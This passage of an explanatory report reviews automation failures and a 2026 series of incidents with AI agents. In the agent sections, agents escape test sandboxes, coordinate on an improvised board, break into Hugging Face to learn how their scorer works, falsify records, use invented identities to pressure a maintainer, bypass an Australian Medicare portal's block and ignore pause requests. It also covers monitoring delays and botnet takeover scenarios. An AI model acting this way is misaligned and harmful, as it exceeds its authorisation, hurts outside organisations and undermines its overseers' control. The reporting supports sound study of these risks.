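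The loss of control was global but short. Thousands of organisations made repairs at the same time, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, leaving a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

Although this particular defect was unknown, faulty security updates were a known danger. In April 2010 an update from McAfee, another security company, had disabled computers by treating an essential Windows file as a virus. Releasing software in stages is a standard precaution against such failures, but CrowdStrike adopted it for these rules only after the outage. It also began letting customers choose when to receive them.

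However, CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that software with paused updates becomes less effective over time. A bank that waits a day gives other companies time to discover a faulty rule, but it lacks the newest protection against attackers during that day.

### Tracking: dependence on satellites

Tracking has become far less intrusive than some of the 2006 respondents expected. Michael Dahan, a professor at Sapir Academic College in Israel, told Pew Research Center that every newborn in industrialised countries would receive an identification chip before 2020, which did not happen. Instead, people began to carry phones that can use satellites to report their location, and transport came to depend on the same satellites.

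A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out, which is called jamming. A more sophisticated transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing. Jamming is usually obvious because the position disappears, but the display may look normal during spoofing, which makes spoofing more dangerous in that respect. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in an obvious way applies well here.

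In 2001 the Volpe Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, warned that transport was becoming dependent on easily disrupted satellite signals, and recommended backups. Nine years later the US government switched off Loran-C, a ground-based navigation system that could have served as one. Governments and companies therefore knew of the danger early but let the dependence grow, because satellite positioning was cheap and nearly always worked.

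By 2017, captains in the Black Sea were reporting that their satellite navigation receivers placed them at an airport on land. Interference has since become much more common, particularly near wars. The International Air Transport Association reported that the number of times aircraft lost the satellite signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts suspected that interference had corrupted its position data.

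Pilots and ships' officers remain in charge and can navigate by other instruments. But a false position can spread through several systems at once. For instance, an aircraft's ground-warning system may tell the pilot to climb when no ground is near, and a crew that has had many such false warnings may hesitate over a real one.

An airline cannot stop other people's transmitters from interfering with satellite navigation, but it can reduce its dependence on the signal. In April 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, because landing there required a satellite signal that had become unreliable. Flights resumed in June, after the airport introduced an approach that used ground-based equipment. Alejandro Pisanty, of ICANN and the Internet Society, had joked in 2006 that designers had better start putting hydraulic steering back into aeroplanes. The Tartu case supports the equivalent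 advice for navigation, which is to keep equipment that works without satellites.

Reversing the dependence everywhere would be much harder than at one airport. Phone networks, power grids and banks also use satellite signals to keep accurate time. Alternatives exist, but they cost money and bring little benefit until something goes wrong.

### Trading software and the flash crash

Two other warnings from 2006 were about distributed control rather than the three areas the prediction named. Henry Potts of University College London thought traders' decision-making software had already caused unwanted effects. He may have been thinking of October 1987, when programs that sold automatically as prices fell contributed to a stock market crash.

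A clearer example came on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. US regulators described what happened in a joint report that September:

1. In a market that was already nervous, an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the value of a group of shares.
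2. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other.
4. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If other programs pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, although no additional investor wants to buy. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but in this case the sign was unreliable. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this one seller caused. American prosecutors also charged a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

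Humans reacted too slowly to matter at the worst moment. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped the fall in futures by pausing trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon afterwards, though some individual shares continued to trade for as little as one cent or as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, but people who had sold at somewhat less extreme prices were left with their losses.

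In response to the 1987 crash, the United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend all trading after a large fall. The fall in 2010 was not quite large enough to trigger them, so regulators added pauses for individual shares. From 2013 they replaced those pauses with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. They also lowered the market-wide thresholds, and the revised breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

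Safeguards can interact badly too. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual shares and funds triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares in them were not trading. Potts was right that distributed control can have effects nobody wants, but in share trading those effects have proved manageable, largely because exchanges can halt all trading at once and cancel completed trades.

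### Power grids and the Iberian blackout

Electricity grids have no equivalent way to cancel a mistake. Howard Rheingold, a writer on technology and society, told Pew Research Center in 2006 that the grid was already too complex to control predictably at all times. He expected other automated systems to become far more complex.

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

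Part of the power in a grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, and many generators in Spain were absorbing it that day. But a generator also disconnects automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage elsewhere rises further and more generators disconnect.

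The main losses happened in seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

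An emergency system then automatically cut off customers, which normally helps when supply falls short of demand. It could not stop a collapse driven by excessive voltage, and the disconnected customers also stopped absorbing reactive power.

Automatic protection drove the cascade in the blackout. Some of it was also badly set, and pv magazine reports that certain generators disconnected at voltages below the regulatory limits. Devices that were each protecting their own equipment together brought down the grid, which is the kind of interaction Potts and Rheingold feared.

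But more automation elsewhere might have prevented the blackout. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of this capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of it earlier, when the voltage was low, and according to Power Magazine they did not have time to decide to reconnect it. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation as one of the causes.

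Human rules also mattered. Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. The voltage limits also left almost no margin for error. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts in normal operation, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440.

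The best explanation is that automation made the failure fast, while poor coordination and weak rules made the grid vulnerable. Replacing the automatic protection with people would have been worse, because nobody could have made the necessary decisions within 24 seconds.

There had been warnings. EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that generators had often disconnected as a result. After Spain and Portugal became separated from the rest of the European grid in July 2021, ACER, the energy regulators' agency, warned in its *Final report power system separation Iberia continental Europe 24 July 2021* that generators that broke the technical rules could cause "uncontrollable and unmanageable breaches" of security. The automatic defences did work during that separation.

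Operators restored power in about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The panel has since recommended measures including better voltage control and closer coordination.

### The Amazon cloud outage

In October 2025 an Amazon data service failed because the automation that managed its internet addresses deleted one by mistake. Many websites and apps rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so the fault affected companies with no direct connection to it. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union had warned in 2006 about the "force-multiplier effects of network failures".

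Computers find a service by looking up its name in the domain name system, a kind of address book for the internet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, drew up lists of addresses for the company's DynamoDB database. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into use. The copies worked independently so that if one failed, the others could continue. The failure happened in this order:

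1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then suffered an unusually long delay.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor installed a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor finally installed its own list, which was now badly out of date, over the newer one.
4. The clean-up process recognised that list as old and deleted it while it was in use.

This left the database's name with no addresses. It also prevented any Enactor from installing another list, so staff had to repair the system by hand.

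The engineers found the source of the fault in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. By then other systems were failing. A program that managed physical servers had such a backlog that its tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers experimented cautiously, then reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service, and engineers switched off that automation too. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

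For the first few hours, many customers could not open a support request. AWS had moved its support site to another region as planned, but a related system sent the site invalid data, which caused it to lock out legitimate users.

People regained control by turning the automation off. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect, but did not propose to do without them permanently. It maintains hundreds of thousands of these address records for services such as DynamoDB, and says that automation is crucial to keeping them up to date. It was already known that other services depended on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 failure of the same database in the US-East region that also affected other services.

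### The verdict on the prediction

The next table applies the four questions to all seven cases.

| Case | Human input | Power to stop the system | Danger known beforehand | Harm reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None in calculating and sending debts | Yes for the government, no for recipients | Yes | Much of the money, but not the deaths or distress |
| Face-recognition arrests | Present, but deferential | Yes | Yes | Prosecutors dropped charges, but people had already spent time in jail |
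| CrowdStrike | People wrote the rules and software checked them | Yes, but only after millions of crashes | In general, but not the specific defect | Almost entirely within ten days, except for lost business |
| Satellite interference | Crews still navigate | Crews can use other instruments but cannot stop the interference | Yes, since at least 2001 | Only where backups exist |
| Flash crash | Little in individual trades | Yes, through an automatic pause | Yes, since 1987 | Mostly |
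| Iberian blackout | None in protection, but too slow in voltage control | Not in time | Partly | Power returned within 16 hours |
| Amazon outage | None in routine address changes | Yes, after several hours | In general, but not the specific defect | Service returned the same day |

The three named areas had reached different points by the 2020 deadline.

| Area | By 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
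| Surveillance | Right that some systems ran without human checks. Wrong that nobody would recognise the danger or be able to end it | Much the same, with tighter rules in some places after people had come to harm |
| Security | Right that automatic updates would become routine. No case here shows a loss of control by that date | Partly right: one update caused a worldwide failure, which people reversed |
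| Tracking | Wrong about people dropping out of navigation, but right about dependence | Closest to the prediction, because interference has spread and the dependence is hard to undo |

The prediction was most accurate about missing human input and least accurate in assuming that people would not see the dangers until too late. In the Robodebt case, lawyers, tribunals and journalists saw the problem, but the government continued the scheme for years. Warnings about satellite signals came two decades before interference became common. Better detection would not have helped much in either case, because the people who had the warnings either could not act or did not want to.

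Sean Mead, an internet consultant, came closer to the truth in 2006. He expected the first damage from autonomous technology to lead to safeguards, much as germs provoke an immune response. Circuit breakers, staged updates and Detroit's rules on arrests all fit this pattern. But somebody has to suffer the first damage, and the response works only if the system can survive it.

These cases do not show how often automated systems fail, because they were chosen for how badly they failed. AWS publishes summaries only for events with broad and significant effects, according to its post-event summaries page, so a reader who knew its systems only from those summaries would overestimate how often they fail. If CrowdStrike sent out three updates a day for five years and one caused a disaster, the failure rate would be only about one in 5,500, but that one failure crashed 8.5 million computers. A useful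 estimate of risk therefore needs both the failure rate and the size of the damage.

Famous cases can also make automation look safer than it is. Half a million mistaken debt notices eventually led to a public inquiry, but fifty might have gone unnoticed. Nobody has a complete count of police face recognition searches or the resulting false arrests, so even a rough failure rate is impossible to calculate. A fair test would also count the failures of the human systems that automation replaced, including wrongful arrests based on mistaken witness accounts before police had software.

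## How much do AI agents now do without human input?

In one widely used coding tool, AI agents usually work for less than a minute before they finish, ask a question or get interrupted. Experienced users let them act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. In 2026, agents broke into computer systems at several organisations, going far beyond what people had authorised. Most of these cases happened during tests with the normal safeguards switched off, and the people running the agents sometimes took weeks or months to notice.

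### Agents in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. It also uses a sample of 998,481 separate actions, such as running code or sending messages, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

In Claude Code, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest turns have lengthened much more than the typical turn. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to more than 45 minutes. It then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined.

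Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. But the increase was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already work independently for longer than users had been letting them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

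Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, this is a move from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, towards levels 6 and 7, where it goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

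Anthropic thinks the interruptions show that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about three in every hundred turns. We can't tell from the logs how many mistakes they missed in the remaining turns.

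Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it does this more often than people interrupt it. This is a useful check if the agent can detect its own uncertainty.

The customers' agents had less supervision on harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and in 73% overall. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true levels of supervision are probably lower.

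These figures come from Anthropic's customers alone, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. Anthropic could not link customers' separate actions into sessions, see whether anyone checked the work later, or tell whether an action such as a financial trade was real or simulated. The company concludes that regulators should not require human approval of every action. The limits on human review support that conclusion, but Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules.

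Use has grown since then. Anthropic reports in a later analysis that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a website where developers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Neither figure measures how much of the work people leave unsupervised, and both describe software developers rather than businesses in general.

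### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had not given them internet access or any means of contacting each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

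OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

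Many of these agents had been unable to solve their assigned tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on any task within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their results.

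The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test material into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. OpenAI linked the alert to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

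OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it. Rebuilding the service also erased the board, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI later concluded that its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

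Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen passwords. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. Nobody can reliably recall copied data, but the amount taken seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

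People relied on automation to understand the attack as well as to detect it. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran a freely available model on its own computers.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The totals are therefore estimates, but the broad account matches OpenAI's.

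### Real targets in a supposed simulation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models entered real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had authorised the models to attack fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It told them the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left them with access. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training.

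The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was simulated.
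- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, realised that it was real and stopped.

This could mean newer models behave better, but three cases under different conditions are too few to establish it. The second case also shows why a model's own caution is an incomplete safeguard, since Mythos 5 correctly identified the danger and then reasoned that it could proceed anyway.

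The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The software registry's own security system had removed the malicious package after about an hour, and Anthropic was helping the two organisations repair the damage. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in September that the company had found a fourth case.

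### Test runs on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave real people and organisations alone, because it had not thought that necessary.

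Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

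The activity began on 25 July and triggered a security alert on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. It found no harm from the activity, but said several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped them.

The agents may have behaved this way partly because errors in the instructions led them, in some runs, to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But agents in other runs crossed the same boundaries even when they had the information they needed.

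### A question about medical spending

An AI agent entered an Australian government website on 18 June during a research task, not a hacking test. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. The website was a portal for aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way round the block and accessed both public and non-public files.

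Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not notice the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company waited until 10 September to email the agency, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived.

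Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Services Australia has since worked to fix the weakness, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform.

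The damage was slight, but the case matters because the task was ordinary. But the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case does not show how often customers' agents would do the same.

### How long detection took

The next table compares when the organisations running the agents and those affected by them found out.

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Organisation running the agents noticed | Affected organisation found out |
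|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23–24 July | 27 July, when Anthropic contacted it |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | A project maintainer spotted the code |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |

Most of these delays lasted far longer than the agents needed to do their work. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the affected organisations might never have found out if the developers had not searched old records and told them. AISI noticed fastest, but through general network monitoring that was not designed to watch the agents.

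Companies that detect a problem faster may not intervene faster. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint describes an agent that left its sandbox during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could show that the alert was false. It is unclear whether this alert was one of those.

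### How often it happens

The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of lost control but told investigators about more than 80. These were not all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that all large AI developers face such risks and that the lawsuit singles out one of them, according to Inc. Russia. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Both totals could be accurate if one list includes every blocked attempt and another only successful break-ins.

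Such counts should also be compared with the number of runs. Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or one in 23,500, involved a break-in. One in 12 of AISI's runs included an unauthorised action. AISI's rate was about 1,900 times as high, but its agents had open internet access and sometimes faulty instructions, and it also counted failed attempts.

OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and test runs. If it found 80 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be one per 25 million runs. But this counts the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. Even at such a low rate, a company with a billion runs a month would have 40 incidents a month.

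Rates from tests are a poor guide to ordinary use because the conditions differ so much. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But companies run agents internally without all of these protections, and much of the risk may come from that use.

People can also wrongly blame agents for failures. After technical problems at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary explanations for three of the failures: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

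### The 2006 prediction

The Hugging Face attack is an example of the "distributed control" in the 2006 scenario. Engineers decide which controllers to connect in a power grid, but the agents at OpenAI connected themselves when they were supposed to work separately. They divided up the work and shared what they found.

One agent gave out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. But no agent directed the whole group. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and others refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

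The agents also replaced human approval with their own. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. In the scenario, agents took over activities from people, but here they also decided what they were allowed to do.

The rest of the prediction fits less well. People recognised the dangers, published detailed reports and repaired most of the known damage, which counts against "impossible to reverse". But these incidents are weaker evidence that people can stop agents in time, because people discovered the Anthropic and Medicare incidents weeks after the runs responsible had ended.

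The damage may also have been reversible because the agents had limited aims. They were seeking answers or better test results, and they ran on computers their developers could switch off. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that. But a botnet could keep running on other people's machines after the developer had shut down its own computers, so the methods that ended the July attack might not be enough.

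## Can people take control back?

People can usually stop an automated system, so the word "impossible" in the 2006 prediction has been too strong for most cases so far. But the losses from stopping a system may be greater than anyone will accept, or the people who want to stop it may lack the authority. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after agents broke into other organisations' computers, but resumed training within weeks. The US government has refused to slow AI development, and the European Union has postponed its main rules on human oversight until December 2027.

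### Three obstacles to reversal

An attempt to reverse a dangerous dependence on technology can fail for three reasons:

- Nobody has the technical means to stop the system.
- Somebody could stop it, but nobody will bear the cost.
- Nobody has both the authority and an incentive to decide.

On technical means, Fred Baker replied that people could unplug the machines. That works if they know which machine to unplug, can reach it and act in time. A botnet of a million hijacked machines would be very hard to stop. Even if their owners cleaned 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 might be enough to infect the others again.

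Pekka Nikander of Ericsson Research told Pew Research Center that no technical change is irreversible as long as people control the police and other armed forces. A state that can send officers into a data centre can enforce a decision to close it. But he added that the reversal might take the form of "a socioeconomic collapse". For example, a government could order every bank and phone network to stop using satellite time signals immediately, but payments and calls might fail.

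Leigh Estabrook said that people always have control but often choose to give it up, which was a point about authority and incentives. For example, the government could have ended Robodebt, but the welfare recipients who most wanted it to end could not.

Other respondents were less certain. Arent Greve, a professor at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration, put the chance that these systems would develop at about 30%, and expected some to be reversible and others not. Glenn Ricart, a board member of the Internet Society, expected automation to have unintended consequences that might kill people, but did not think it would be impossible to reverse "such things". He must have meant the systems rather than the deaths. Stopping a system is usually easier than repairing the damage it has done.

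| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No technical means | A botnet on hijacked computers | Running systems only on machines that their owner can find and switch off |
| Unbearable cost | Dependence on satellite time signals | Paying for a backup before anyone needs it |
| No authority or incentive | Robodebt | Giving an independent body the power to stop the system |

### How technologies become hard to change

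In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. A British Royal Commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the effects of mass car ownership, they had built towns around cars.

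Collingridge thought people could still have some control over technology. Because they cannot foresee most harm, he advised them to choose technologies that are cheap to correct. A region that needs 1,000 megawatts of electricity could build one huge power station in ten years, or ten small ones, one after another. If the first small station has a design fault, engineers can change the other nine.

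The dilemma does not fit satellite navigation or Robodebt. In both cases, officials had clear warnings while change was still fairly easy, so ignorance cannot explain why they did not act.

The political theorist Langdon Winner offered a better explanation in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that a large technical system works only if its surroundings suit it, so people rearrange the surroundings, even though the machines have no will of their own. People may then change their goals to match what the system can do, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests, for example, might begin to teach mainly what such tests can measure. Once its goals had changed, it would have no obvious reason to remove the software.

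Winner suggested sometimes disconnecting a system to find out how much people depend on it. For example, a hospital could work without its diagnostic AI one day a month. This would reveal lost skills and missing backups while the AI was still available, and it would give staff the kind of practice Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described two ways to lose control in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article for *Wired* in 2000. One was dependence. Joy quoted a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by Kurzweil. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because their decisions bring better results. Eventually society becomes so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide, even though people still have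 the technical means to do it.

Joy also worried that engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might copy themselves, so that one mistake could spread beyond anyone's control. People would then also lack the technical means to take control back. He proposed "relinquishment", or deciding not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

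The precedent of biological weapons shows that a state can abandon a technology, but it is a weak guide to AI. Biological weapons had limited military value and earned no revenue, whereas AI companies earn billions of dollars. The Soviet Union also secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how people might lose control without any machine rebelling. The argument has five steps:

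1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles.
3. Organisations that keep people in the roles fall behind their competitors, so they replace them even if their members would prefer not to.
4. As institutions need people less, strikes, boycotts and votes lose some of their force.
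5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. A company that doesn't need workers, for instance, can put pressure on a government that no longer depends on taxing wages.

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is similar, but it mainly concerns owners who no longer need workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners may lose control too, because competition forces them to hand over their own decisions to AI.

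The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote. This suggests that legal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that nobody has seen how a state behaves when it depends on almost no human work.

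### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in control. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, deciding to use them and reorganising work around them. Methods can improve quickly while the later stages take decades. Factories, for instance, needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to change their layouts and working practices. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

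Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control goes beyond a person approving every action to include audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and devices that make it fail safely. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. They would rather build many defences against failure and misuse than restrict who may develop AI.

The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will replace people and whether people will use the time they have to protect their position. Neither side's argument depends on a sudden revolt by machines.

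The evidence that autonomous automation speeds up technological change is mixed. AI companies handed much more of their research to their own tools within months. But software is an easy case, because programmers can test the results easily and need no new buildings. In the wider economy, productivity figures still show no clear effect of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

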